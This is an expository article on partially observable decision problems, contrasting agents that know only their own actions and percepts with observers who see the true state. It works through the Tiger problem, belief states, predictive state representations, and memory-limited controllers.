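# Agents that know only their own actions and percepts, compared with observers who know the true environment

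## What does the agent see, and what does the observer know?

In the theory of sequential decisions, an agent is anything that acts on its surroundings step by step and gets information back, such as a thermostat, a chess program, a robot or an animal. Everything outside the agent is its environment. Researchers in reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn by trial and error), control engineering and operations research all use this model, and much of their work depends on a difference in knowledge between agent and observer. The agent has only the record of its own actions and the information it has received. An observer who built the environment, or who analyses it on paper, may know how it works and what its current state is. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) begins with a robot in a large office building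 whose sensors sometimes mistake a corridor for a corner. A person who has the floor plan and is watching the robot knows where it is, but the robot has to work out its location from its past actions and unreliable sensor readings.

### Actions, percepts and histories

At each time step *t* the agent takes an action aₜ and then receives a percept eₜ. In Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis on agents in very general environments, the percept has two parts: an observation oₜ, such as a camera image, and a reward rₜ, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. The history is the full sequence of actions and percepts up to now:

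hₜ = a₁ e₁ a₂ e₂ … aₜ₋₁ eₜ₋₁

A policy π gives the probability π(aₜ | hₜ) that the agent takes action aₜ next, given the history hₜ of its past actions and percepts. The true state of the world is not an input to the policy, so if two different situations produce the same history, the agent must choose its next action with the same probabilities in both.

To describe the world behind the percepts, most authors add an environment state *s*: the true condition of the world at a moment, which together with the action fixes the probabilities of what happens next. In a maze, *s* might be the agent's exact position. A world with hidden states is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Besides its lists of possible states, actions and observations, it has four ingredients:

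- b₀(s), the probability that the world starts in state *s*;
- T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*;
- O(o | s′, a), the probability of observation *o* after action *a* has led to *s′*;
- R(s, a), the expected reward for taking action *a* in state *s*.

"Markov" means that, given the current state and action, what happens next does not depend on earlier history. When the observation always reveals the state, a partially observable Markov decision process becomes an ordinary Markov decision process, or MDP.

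An agent needs its history to tell apart places that look the same. A robot that treats its latest observation as the state will do the same thing in all of them. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman warn in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* that even the best policy based only on the latest observation can perform arbitrarily badly.

Leike's own definition of an environment is more general and does not use states. An environment μ is a function that takes a history and an action and returns probabilities for the next percept, μ(eₜ | hₜ, aₜ). Every POMDP yields such a function when the percept probabilities are averaged over the hidden states, with each state weighted by its probability given the history. Conversely, any such function can be written as a POMDP with infinitely many states by treating each possible history as a state. Hidden states are therefore one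 way to organise a description of the world, often a compact one, but the agent observes only the percepts. Leike notes that in this general setting, no summary simpler than the history is guaranteed to keep everything that matters.

### Three positions, and what separates them

The literature contains at least three kinds of agent or observer, which differ in what they see and what they know. A *state-seeing observer* sees the environment's current state and knows its rules (T, O and R). A *model-knowing agent* knows the rules but sees only its own history. A *history-only learner* sees only its own history and does not know the rules.

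The model-knowing agent has what Leike calls a planning problem. It has the true description of the environment, and the difficulty is computing what to do. The history-only learner has a learning problem, which is a harder kind of problem because the learner must get the description from experience. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey, likewise treats uncertainty about the state separately from uncertainty about the model. An agent can have either kind of uncertainty without the other. A robot with a perfect map and poor sensors knows exactly how the building is laid out but not where it is. In an unfamiliar video game where the screen shows everything, the player can see the state but doesn't know what the buttons do.

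Both definitions above give the agent its entire history, which grows at every step. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) uses the term *agent state* for whatever the agent keeps instead of the full history, updated from the previous agent state, the latest action and the new observation. The last few frames of a video game are a common choice. Such a summary may discard information the agent later needs, even if the agent knows the rules perfectly.

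A realistic learner therefore does worse than an observer who sees the state because it cannot see the state, does not know the rules and does not remember everything. A theoretical result may measure the effect of only some of these limits. *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2023), for example, studies a learner's regret, which is the reward it loses compared with a reference policy over the same period. The reference is the best policy for an agent that knows the true probabilities but still acts on actions and observations alone. A learner whose regret per episode shrinks to zero has caught up with that agent, but it may still earn much less than an observer who could see the state.

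All of this assumes that the agent and environment are separate and exchange only actions and percepts. Leike calls this the dualistic model and considers it accurate for a program playing chess or Go, but often false for real-world agents, which are part of the environment and run on its physics. Such an embedded agent also differs from the outside observer because the environment it is trying to learn about includes the agent itself.

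### The Tiger problem

A small puzzle illustrates the first two differences. An agent stands before two closed doors. A tiger is behind one and a prize is behind the other, and both arrangements are equally likely. Opening the prize door earns a reward of 10, and opening the tiger door brings a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, with a penalty of 1. It then hears the tiger behind one of the doors, and that door is the correct one 85% of the time.

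Kaelbling and colleagues repeat this game, placing the tiger again after each door is opened. The version here ends when a door opens, as in the experiments of *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs* (2018), and counts later rewards at full value.

The state-seeing observer has nothing to think about. It sees the tiger, opens the other door and gets 10.

The model-knowing agent knows every number in the description above and lacks a single fact, the tiger's position. If it opens a door at random, it can expect (10 − 100)/2 = −45. So it listens. Suppose it hears the tiger on the left. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the tiger really is there, by comparing how often a "left" report arises with the tiger on the left against how often it arises at all:

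P(left | one report) = (0.85 × 0.5) / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

That sounds like good evidence, and it is still not enough to act on. Opening the right-hand door now has an expected payoff of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. The penalty is ten times the prize, so the agent must be more than about 91% sure before opening is better than breaking even. If it listens again and hears the tiger on the left a second time, the old answer of 0.85 takes the place of the starting 0.5:

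P(left | two agreeing reports) = (0.85 × 0.85) / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) ≈ 0.97

Opening the right-hand door is now worth 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 100, or about 6.7. This leaves out the 2 points already lost by listening, which the agent can't recover. If the second report had contradicted the first, the probability would have returned to 0.5, because it depends only on how many more reports favor one side than the other.

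The agent does best if it listens until one side leads by three reports, which earns it about 5.2 points on average after subtracting the points lost to listening. Opening at a lead of two earns about 4.0. Waiting for a lead of four earns only 4.2, because the extra listening loses more points than the extra certainty gains. In this game, then, even a perfect reasoner that can't see the state averages only slightly more than half of the observer's 10 points.

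### The belief state and the model behind it

The probability that the agent carried from one report to the next is a *belief state*, the probability distribution over environment states given the history and a known model. The agent needs the full distribution because the most likely state alone doesn't determine what it should do. The Tiger agent has the same best guess at 0.85 and at 0.99, but it should listen at 0.85 and open a door at 0.99.

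In a general POMDP the update has two steps. After action *a*, the agent first predicts where the world has probably gone, by passing its old belief *b* through the transition probabilities. It then corrects the prediction by how well each possible state accounts for the observation *o*:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum is the prediction. The factor in front is the correction, and the denominator rescales the results so they add up to 1.

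In the Tiger problem, listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step changes nothing. It does change the belief in another example from Kaelbling and colleagues, a row of four squares in which the third is the goal. The agent can tell only whether it is on the goal. Its moves succeed 90% of the time and otherwise go the opposite way, and a wall at each end keeps it in the row. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be on any of the other three squares, and it moves east. Prediction alone gives probabilities of about 0.07, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.30 for the four squares. The agent then observes that it is not on the goal, which rules out the third square, and rescaling the rest gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. The prediction step is easy to leave out. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), who attach a belief tracker to a language model in *Belief-State Engine*, report that an earlier version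 of their algorithm omitted it, which gives wrong beliefs whenever the state can change.

The belief state is useful because it can replace the history. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that once the agent has computed it correctly, no further detail about past actions and observations would tell the agent more about the current state or help it increase its reward. The belief is therefore a sufficient statistic. Policies can then take beliefs as their input, and the hidden-state problem becomes an ordinary MDP whose "states" are probability distributions. This MDP is often very hard to solve, but an optimal policy for it is also optimal for the original problem.

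The formula uses the transition and observation probabilities, T and O, but the agent's history contains neither. *The Bayesian Agent* (2012), an essay, presents the belief as everything an agent can possibly know about the world. A reader objected that the agent has only its observations, and asked where T and O come from. The author conceded the point and answered that the designer supplies them. Engineers can build Martian gravity into a rover before launch, but the rover has to measure the wind at the landing site. The answer is fair for rovers, but it means that the essay's agent is a model-knowing one.

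The same discussion illustrates how people who make the same observation and reason correctly can reach different conclusions because their models differ. Each of a hundred recording studios is in use on half of all days. A red light outside marks a session, except at one studio where the signal is reversed. Three people stand outside that studio with its light on. The first doesn't know what the lights mean and keeps the probability of a session at 50%. The second knows the system but not which studio has the reversed signal, and is 99% sure there is a session. The third knows that this studio has the reversed signal, and is certain there is no session.

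Tang and colleagues write that for a history-only learner, "the belief state itself can no longer be computed". The usual solution is to treat the unknown rules as part of the hidden state and keep a probability distribution over them too. *Monte Carlo Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) does this for the Tiger problem with an unknown listening accuracy. The agent starts as if it had already heard five correct reports and three wrong ones, so it expects an error rate of 37.5%, when the true rate is 15%. Two reports that the tiger is on the left therefore raise the probability that it is there to only 0.71, and opening the other door has an expected payoff of about −21. The learner would need eight agreeing reports in a row before opening a door had a positive expected payoff, whereas the agent that knew the model needed two. In the experiment, the learner plays a hundred rounds and can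 correct its estimate because each opened door shows whether the preceding reports were right. In the one-shot game, it gets this information only after its final decision.

Even this learner knows the rewards and knows that the tiger stays put while it listens, and it starts out expecting reports to be right more often than wrong. The learner in Tang and colleagues also has more than its history to work with. It is given the lists of possible states, actions and observations, the reward function, and a prior distribution over everything else. Agents can therefore know more or less of the rules, and more listening would never supply some of the knowledge they lack. For example, an agent that doesn't assume reports are right more often than wrong might hear "left" 85 times in 100. That record could come from a tiger on the left and hearing that is right 85% of the time, or from a tiger on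 the right and hearing that is wrong 85% of the time.

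## Which differences in the world can the agent detect?

An agent that can only listen may be unable to distinguish a tiger on the left from a tiger on the right that it usually hears on the left. The observer counts these as two states, but they are one state to the agent. The agent can also divide what the observer treats as a single state, because different histories of actions and percepts may lead to it.

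### States that merge and histories that split

*An enactivist-inspired mathematical model of cognition* (Weinstein, Sakcak and LaValle, 2022) describes a robot in a corridor of five squares. The two end squares smell bad, and the robot can sense only this smell. It can turn around or step forward, but stepping into a wall leaves it in place. An observer counts ten states, since the robot can be on any of the five squares and face either way.

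The robot cannot tell whether it is one square to the right of the centre, facing right, or one square to the left of the centre, facing left. In both cases it reaches a bad smell after one step forward, or after three steps if it turns around first. The two states are mirror images, and any sequence of turns and steps produces the same sequence of smells from both. The other eight states form mirror pairs in the same way. The robot can find out whether the nearer wall is ahead of it or behind it, but not whether it is at the left or the right end of the corridor.

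In general, two true states are one state for the agent if every course of action gives the same percept probabilities from both.

Conversely, agents can hold different beliefs when the state of the world is the same, as in the Tiger problem. Suppose the tiger is on the left. An agent that has heard "left" twice gives this a probability of 0.97. An agent that has heard "right" twice, which happens about 2% of the time, gives it a probability of 0.03 and is close to opening the left door, where the tiger is.

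Some differences between histories don't matter. For example, "left, right" and "right, left" both return the agent to 0.5. Marzen (2025), in *Resource-rational reinforcement learning and sensorimotor causal states, and resource-rational maximiners*, groups two histories together when they give the same probability distribution over the states of the world. These groups are exactly the belief states. An older definition, which Marzen takes from Still, groups histories that give the same probabilities for future observations. The two groupings usually agree but can differ.

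### The agent's distinctions inside the observer's

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the part of the world that an animal can perceive and affect. Ay and Löhr (2018) express this idea mathematically in *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*. They start from what they call a distinction, a set of world states such that the agent's internal state is always enough to decide whether the world is in the set.

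If the agent can decide whether the world is in a given set of states, it can decide whether the world is outside that set. If it can decide whether the world is in each set of a sequence, it can decide whether the world is in at least one of them. A collection of sets that has these two properties and contains the empty set is a *sigma-algebra*. An agent that sorts the world into *n* classes has a sigma-algebra of 2ⁿ sets, one for each combination of classes. The list of classes carries the same information as the sigma-algebra in a finite world but may carry less in an infinite one, so Ay and Löhr work with the sigma-algebra.

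The observer's sigma-algebra contains every reasonable distinction between world states. The agent's is a smaller part of it, containing only the distinctions that could affect the sensor readings under some sequence of actions. Ay and Löhr illustrate the gap with a world of five states and an agent that can only watch, through a sensor that reads 0 or 1.

| State | Reading | Next state |
|---|---|---|
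| 1 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 2 or 3, equally likely |
| 2 | always 0 | 4 |
| 3 | always 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 4 |
| 5 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 5 |

A world that starts in state 1, 4 or 5 produces fair coin tosses forever. From state 1, the second reading depends on whether the world has moved to state 2 or state 3, but that move is itself a fair coin toss. The agent therefore has three classes, {1, 4, 5}, {2} and {3}, and eight distinctions, while the observer has 32.

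An intermediate observer knows the transition rules and wants categories that fit them. This observer has to separate state 1 from states 4 and 5, because only state 1 leads to 2 or 3, but can keep 4 and 5 together. This makes four classes and 16 distinctions. Ay and Löhr prove that the agent's sigma-algebra is always contained in this intermediate one. The agent could not separate state 1 from states 4 and 5 even from infinitely many readings.

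But the agent can predict its readings perfectly with a model that is wrong about the mechanism. Suppose it imagines a world in which states 1, 4 and 5 all lead to state 5. Its three classes then fit the transition rules, and every reading has the same probability as in the true world. It could equally well imagine that all three states lead to state 2 or 3 with equal probability. States 2 and 3 would then keep recurring, although in the true world neither can occur more than once.

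Ay and Löhr prove that a simplification of this kind exists if the set of world states is compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and the sensors and transitions vary continuously with the state. Every finite world meets these conditions. The result covers only what the agent senses, so the simplified world may differ from the true one in other ways.

An agent that knows the model can know things it could not learn from sensor readings alone. If it knows the rules in the table and that the world started in state 1, it can infer from a second reading of 0 that the world is in state 2, and from a second reading of 1 that the world is in state 3. In both cases, it expects later readings to be fair coin tosses. Marzen's definition treats these two histories as different because the agent's beliefs differ, while Still's treats them as the same. Knowing which state it is in helps the agent only if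 the two states have different rewards.

Actions enlarge the agent's *Umwelt* only through the percepts that follow them. Under Ay and Löhr's definition, an agent without sensors cannot distinguish any states of the world, however much its actions change it, while a passive observer may distinguish many.

### States as predictions

If hidden states matter to the agent only through the percepts they lead to, it may be possible to leave them out and describe the agent's situation by its predictions. Rivest and Schapire did this in *Diversity-Based Inference of Finite Automata* for deterministic automata, in which the current state and the action determine what happens next. In the simplest case, a test is a sequence of actions followed by one yes-or-no sensor reading. Two tests are equivalent if they give the same answer in every state. The *diversity* of the automaton is the number of classes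 of equivalent tests.

The diversity *D* of an automaton with *n* states lies between log₂ *n* and 2ⁿ, if no two states give the same answers to every test. Each class of tests has its own list of *n* yes-or-no answers, one per state, and there are only 2ⁿ such lists. *D* classes can distinguish at most 2ᴰ states, so *D* must be at least log₂ *n*.

The number of distinct predictions an agent must track can be far smaller than the number of states, but it can also be larger. For example, an agent might face one lamp in a ring of ten, each on or off. It can turn the ring one step either way and see whether the lamp in front is on. The ring has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, but every test amounts to asking whether a particular lamp is on, so the diversity is ten. By contrast, a single lamp with three buttons, one that switches it on, one that switches it off and one that reverses it, has two states but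 four classes of tests. "Press on, then look" always gives yes and "press off, then look" always gives no, whatever the state, while looking at once and looking after a reversal give opposite answers.

*Predictive state representations*, or PSRs, extend the idea to worlds that involve chance. *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains* (2023) treats Rivest and Schapire's method as their deterministic predecessor. In a PSR, a test is a sequence of actions and observations, and its probability is the chance of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions. *Predictive State Representations* (2012) derives the model from the system-dynamics matrix, an infinite table with a row for every history and a column for every test, where each entry is the probability of the test after the history. If all the other columns are weighted sums of some *k* columns,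 the tests for those *k* columns are *core tests*. The agent's state is then a list of *k* predictions, one for each core test, from which every other prediction can be calculated.

A PSR never needs more core tests than the POMDP has states. To see why, write u(s) for the probability that a test succeeds when the world starts in state *s*. After history *h*, the test has probability

P(test | h) = Σₛ b(s) u(s)

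where *b* is the belief state. Every column of the table therefore comes from a list of *n* numbers, one for each state, and at most *n* such lists can be independent of one another.

For the listening part of the Tiger problem, two core tests are enough, "listen and hear left" and "listen and hear right". Call their probabilities *p* and *q*. At the start, both are 0.5. The probability of hearing "left" twice in a row turns out to be

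P(left, left) = 0.8725 *p* − 0.1275 *q*

which is 0.3725 at the start. Once the agent has heard "left", it divides this by the old *p* to get the new one, 0.3725 / 0.5 = 0.745. After a second "left" report, the same calculation gives 0.829. These predictions correspond to beliefs of 0.85 and 0.97 that the tiger is on the left, but nothing in the calculation refers to a tiger. The agent still needs to know what happens when it opens a door, and it can have predictions for that too.

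The weight on *q* is negative, which a probability in a POMDP cannot be. Allowing negative weights lets PSRs describe more worlds. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) notes that some systems have a finite number of core tests, yet no POMDP with finitely many states can model them. So hidden states are not always the more compact description, even for the observer.

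This gives a history-only learner something it could in principle check, since it can carry out a test and see whether it succeeds. It still has to discover which tests are core tests and learn the weights, both of which the agent in the Tiger calculation had from the start.

In *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)*, Ring (2021) proposes that all knowledge reduces to predictions about one's own senses and actions. For example, "my keys are in my pocket" would mean that if I put my hand in my pocket, I will feel the keys. Ring supports this hypothesis with a thought experiment in which an agent builds up from touch and pixels to something like the concepts of walls, rooms and floor plans.

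Experiments give some support to the more modest claim that predictions can represent such concepts. In *Grounding Abstraction is Predictive Representations*, Tanner, Bulitko and colleagues gave an agent a one-bit sensor and found that its predictions were enough to represent "in a corner" or "in a room". However, the designer chose these categories and supplied labelled examples of them.

### The smallest set of categories that works

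Weinstein and colleagues call a set of categories *sufficient* if the agent's current category and next action always determine its next category, and they ask how few categories such a set can have. In the corridor, "smell" and "no smell" are not sufficient. The robot smells nothing either in the middle or one square from the wall it is facing, but a step forward from these two places leads to different categories, so it has to divide "no smell" further. Giving every true state its own category would always work, so the interesting case is the coarsest sufficient division.

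Weinstein and colleagues prove that for any deterministic automaton, there is exactly one coarsest sufficient division that keeps the original sensor categories apart. This is because such divisions can be combined. Suppose one merges states *x* and *y*, and another merges *y* and *z*. After any action, the first still merges the successors of *x* and *y*, and the second those of *y* and *z*. Combining their mergers puts all three states together, and the resulting division is still sufficient. Combining all such divisions gives one at least as coarse as any of them, which is therefore the only coarsest one.

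For the robot that turns and steps, this division consists of the five mirror pairs. A second robot in the same corridor has the same nose but moves directly left or right, without turning. It has five states and needs to distinguish all of them. Both robots end up with five categories, but the categories differ. The second robot can tell the two ends of the corridor apart, because moving left takes it away from one smell and not from the other. The differences an agent can detect therefore depend on its body as well as its environment.

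An agent with only one question to answer can need far fewer internal states than the environment has. In another of their examples, two bodies move around a ring-shaped room that three light beams divide into regions. The agent learns which beam a body has crossed, but not which body crossed it or in which direction. It has to determine only whether the two are in the same region. The environment has infinitely many states because each includes the bodies' exact positions, but the agent needs only four. One represents "together", and each of the other three represents "apart, with this beam between them". If the bodies are together and one crosses beam *a*, they are apart with *a* between them, and a second crossing of *a* brings them together again.

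Uniqueness depends on determinism and on every action being available in every state. Weinstein and colleagues give a counterexample with five states and one action, which leads from state 0 to state 3 and from state 2 to state 4. States 3 and 4 have different labels, so states 0 and 2 must be separate. The action isn't available in state 1, so state 1 can join either of them, which gives two equally small divisions. Uniqueness can also fail if the agent may predict its next category from its last two categories rather than from the current one alone.

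Even where the division is unique, the agent may not be able to find it. Weinstein and colleagues test an algorithm that acts at random and splits a category whenever the same action in that category has led to two different results. But it makes the split by randomly dividing the underlying true states into two groups and giving each group its own label. It therefore needs a sensor that can apply the new labels, though it doesn't need the transition rules.

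### Agents with limited memory

So far, two situations have counted as different if some course of action could reveal the difference. But an agent with little memory cannot carry out every course of action. Nixon (2026) works out which differences such an agent can still detect in a finite POMDP over *T* steps, in *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*.

Nixon's probes are finite-state controllers, policies with a fixed number of memory nodes. The current node determines the action, or the probabilities of actions, and each new observation determines the next node. Histories here contain only observations because the controller supplies the actions. To compare two histories of the same length, Nixon takes each controller with at most *m* nodes and computes the probability distribution over all future observations after each history. Nixon then compares the two distributions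 using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. The distance between the histories is the largest distance that any of these controllers produces. If it is zero, none of the controllers can distinguish the histories, and Nixon merges them.

The merged classes become the states of a smaller model, the *quotient*. Two histories with the same future under every controller still match after one more observation, so the next class does not depend on which history in the current class the agent had. Nixon proves that the quotient gives every controller in the family the same observation probabilities as the original world. No model built from histories can do this with fewer classes, and the smallest one is unique apart from the names of its states. The result resembles the Myhill–Nerode theorem of the 1950s, which builds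 the smallest automaton for a language by merging beginnings of strings that can be completed in the same ways.

A smaller family of controllers merges at least as many histories. How many more it merges depends on the family, as the Tiger problem shows. With four steps there are 31 histories, counting the empty one. Controllers that have one node but also know the step number reduce these to 16 classes. The only histories that merge are the 16 complete ones, which form a single class because nothing is left to observe. The other 15 stay separate, even "left, right" and "right, left", because a controller may have listened before one report and opened a door before the other, and only the report after listening is informative. Controllers with one node and no clock must do the same thing at every step. This leaves only 11 classes, because all that matters at a given step is how many times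 the agent has heard "left".

Nixon also allows approximate merging. If the distance between any two histories in a class is at most ε, the expected total reward of any controller in the quotient differs from its true value by at most

L_R · T · ε

The number L_R limits how much the expected reward at one step can change for a given change in the predicted observations. A distance of ε therefore causes an error of at most L_R · ε at each step, and these errors add up over *T* steps.

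When the reward depends only on what the agent sees and does, exact merging preserves each controller's average reward. The quotient gives every sequence of observations the same probability as the original model does. The controller turns observations into actions by the same rule in both models, so every combined sequence of observations and actions also has the same probability, and any quantity computed from that sequence has the same average. Nixon proves this for controllers that know the step number. In small test problems, the best policy for the quotient was always a best policy for the original, but using the quotient did not make planning faster. Planning ten steps of Tiger took about 20 minutes with the exact quotient and roughly one second without it.

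The usual reward in Tiger depends on the tiger's location, which the observations don't reveal. Nixon sets L_R to 110, the difference between the prize of 10 and the penalty of −100, and calls the resulting bound vacuous. Over four steps, a tolerance of 0.1 would allow an error of 44 points, but good play earns only a few.

In the standard repeated game, a report that follows an opened door carries no information. Consider a controller that listens once and then opens the left door at every step. Its first opening has an expected reward of −83.5 if it heard "left" and −6.5 if it heard "right". Its future observations have the same probabilities in both cases, so the distance between the cases is zero while the rewards differ by 77, and no finite L_R, including 110, satisfies Nixon's definition. Nixon does report that planning with the exact quotient lost no reward in Tiger, but the controllers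 in that experiment could not react to what they heard. Their best option was to listen at every step, for a total of −4 over four steps, and planning could find that option even if the quotient preserved little.

One remedy is to include the reward in the percept, as Leike's definition does. The agent then sees the reward, so the exact result applies. The classes may have to be finer, because a controller can now distinguish two histories by their rewards.

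Nixon's method assumes that the transition and observation probabilities are known, so only someone with the true model can calculate the quotient, which describes what a limited agent can tell apart. The classes can also change with the initial belief.

### Percepts that fit a false model

An agent can be badly wrong about the world even when its own model allows every percept it receives. *Optimal Control of Sensor-Induced Illusions on Robotic Agents* (Medici, LaValle and Sakçak, 2025) separates the *intrinsic model*, which the agent uses, from the *extrinsic model*, which describes the world from outside. The agent's estimate is *plausible* if it fits some state in the intrinsic model. A plausible estimate is an *illusion* if it does not correspond to the true state.

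In one simulation, a robot finds its position from the strength of the signals it receives from three towers. In its intrinsic model, each tower transmits at a fixed, known strength, so the robot can calculate its distance from each tower and use the three distances to find its position. In the extrinsic model, a second agent, the producer, can change the transmission strengths and sees the full state of the world. The robot starts at (20, 30) and wants to reach (40, 40). At each step, it moves 30% of the way from its estimated position to its goal. The producer wants the robot to end up at (0, 0).

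To make a robot at (0, 0) believe it is at (40, 40), the producer has to set one tower to about 1.3% of its normal strength, another to 2.6 times and the third to five times. All three signals then indicate the same wrong position. The producer has to match them this way because the robot's model cannot explain three distances that don't meet at one point. In the simulation, the robot came to believe it had arrived after 31 steps.

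The robot gets the same reading at (0, 0) with altered towers as at (40, 40) with normal ones, but these two situations are not equivalent in Ay and Löhr's sense. If the towers stayed at their altered strengths, the signals would change in the wrong way as the robot moved, so the producer has to keep adjusting the towers. Medici and colleagues also try a robot that rejects any estimate too far from its previous one. The producer then takes longer, 64 steps, but still succeeds.

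Neither robot compares the change in its estimate with the movement it has made. In this simulation, the robot moves exactly as it intends. If it accepted only estimates that changed by the amount it had moved, the error in its position could never change, and since it starts with the correct position, the producer could not mislead it. The robot could detect the illusion from its readings and actions, but its intrinsic model allows for movements that it did not make.

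## How large must a policy built on histories be?

An agent that remembers everything can tell all of its histories apart, so its policy needs an action for each one, even though many lead to the same state of the world. An observer who sees the state needs only one action per state.

### Counting policies

Consider an agent with two actions and two possible observations that acts for ten steps. A deterministic policy, which never chooses at random, must name one action for the start, one for each of the two possible first observations, one for each of the four possible pairs of observations, and so on up to the 512 possible sequences of nine. That makes 1,023 decision points. Each can have either action, so there are 2¹⁰²³ policies, or about 9 × 10³⁰⁷. With |A| actions, |O| observations (at least two) and *T* steps, the general formulas are

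decision points: N = 1 + |O| + |O|² + … + |O|ᵀ⁻¹ = (|O|ᵀ − 1) / (|O| − 1)

policies: |A|ᴺ

The count leaves out the agent's own actions, although they are part of the history, because a deterministic policy fixes them in advance and the observations alone determine which history the agent is in. A policy that chooses at random can reach every combination of actions and observations, so it needs a set of probabilities for each of 349,525 histories.

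In a world with ten states and two actions, a stationary policy for an observer who sees the state has ten decision points, because it always takes the same action in the same state. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such policies, and in general |A| to the power of the number of states. With a deadline, the best action may also depend on how many steps remain, but ten states and ten steps still give just 100 decision points. If the deadline is 20 steps, the observer has 200 decision points and the agent has 1,048,575.

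*Partially Observable Decision Processes*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, therefore recommends planning over full histories only when they are short or the designer truncates them. It also describes a more general approach, in which the designer searches for a good *controller*, deciding both what the agent should remember and what it should do.

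The finite-state controllers that Nixon used to compare histories are one kind. In the version that *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) uses, one node is the starting point and each node has a single fixed action. With *m* nodes, there are

|A|ᵐ · m^(m|O|)

such controllers. The first factor counts the ways of choosing an action for each node. The second counts the ways of choosing a next node for each pair of node and observation. Four nodes, two actions and two observations give 2⁴ · 4⁸ = 1,048,576 controllers, however long the agent acts. They can represent at most about a million of the 2¹⁰²³ policies for ten steps, so four nodes are enough only if one of those million is good.

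### Controllers for the Tiger problem

In the Tiger problem, a few nodes are enough. If the agent listens until one side leads by *k* reports and then opens the other door, it needs a listening node for each smaller lead on either side and one for a tie, which makes 2*k* − 1. Adding one node for opening each door brings the total to 2*k* + 1.

To find the average reward, start with the probability *c* that the agent opens the right door. A lead of *k* reports multiplies the odds of an error by 0.15/0.85 = 3/17 a total of *k* times:

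c = 1 / (1 + (3/17)ᵏ)

The average number of reports, *n*, follows from how fast the lead grows. Each report moves the lead one step towards the tiger's true side with probability 0.85 and one step away with probability 0.15, an average movement of 0.7. The lead ends at *k* on the true side with probability *c* and at *k* on the false side otherwise, so its average final value is k(2c − 1). Dividing by 0.7 gives

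n = k(2c − 1) / 0.7

The average total reward is then 10*c* − 100(1 − *c*) − *n*. For a lead of three, *c* is 0.9945 and *n* is 4.24, so the total is 9.95 − 0.55 − 4.24, or about 5.2.

| Lead before opening | Nodes | Chance of opening the right door | Average number of reports | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.850 | 1.00 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.970 | 2.68 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.995 | 4.24 | 5.2 |
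| 4 | 9 | 0.999 | 5.70 | 4.2 |

The state-seeing observer has a policy with two entries, one for each position of the tiger, and earns 10.

A nine-node controller can do as well as a seven-node one by leaving two nodes unused and opening a door at a lead of three. It can't do better, because the agent's belief depends only on the lead, and three is the best lead at which to stop. Even an agent that remembers every report earns no more than 5.2, so seven nodes are enough to match a history policy of any size. The agent misses the other 4.8 points because it can't see the tiger, and more memory doesn't change that.

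A four-node controller, which the table omits, can require a lead of two reports on one side and only one on the other, and it earns about −2.6. Randomness also helps a little. A five-node controller can respond to a second agreeing report by opening the door with probability 3/4, and otherwise staying at the same node and listening again. It earns about 4.1, compared with 4.0 in the table, because it sometimes waits for more evidence than its nodes can record.

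This calculation was easy because the belief depends on a single number, the lead. A designer who did not know this would have to try every seven-node controller with three actions and two observations, and there are 3⁷ · 7¹⁴ of them, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁵.

### Tasks that need more memory

In other tasks, every reduction in memory lowers the reward. *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs* (Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff, 2026) describes a hidden object that moves at random around a ring of *K* squares. At each step, the agent earns one point if it names the object's square. The agent sees the square at the start. At each later step, a beacon reveals it with probability *q*, and otherwise the agent learns only how far the object has just moved. An agent with enough memory is always right, because it can add each movement to the last known position.

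Let *M* be the number of memory nodes, and suppose that *M* is a power of two that divides *K*. If a reward *t* steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its value, where γ is less than 1, Kutay and colleagues prove that the best controller loses exactly

γ(1 − q) / (1 − γ) × (1 − M/K)

compared with unlimited memory. The first factor is the total discounted weight of the steps without a beacon, when the agent needs its memory. The second is the chance of naming the wrong square at such a step. With 16 squares, eight nodes, *q* = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, the agent loses 3.6 of a possible 10 points. It can keep the loss this low by remembering only the remainder when the square's number is divided by eight. It can update the remainder exactly after each movement, and the remainder always narrows the object's position to two opposite squares. With four nodes the loss is 5.4, and with 16 it is zero.

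Kutay and colleagues let the action depend on the latest observation as well as the node. The best Tiger rule then needs only five nodes, because the agent can open a door as soon as it hears the decisive report.

Kutay and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the loss for POMDPs in general. It uses a set of beliefs divided into several groups, where each group requires a different action and any other action incurs at least a certain loss. The bound multiplies this minimum loss by the probability that the agent's belief is in the set and by a measure of how much the agent's memory and latest observation leave unknown about the group. The measure is crude when there are few groups, because it subtracts one bit from the missing information. With two groups, at most one bit can be missing, so the bound is always zero. For the ring, they instead count directly how many squares the nodes can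 tell apart.

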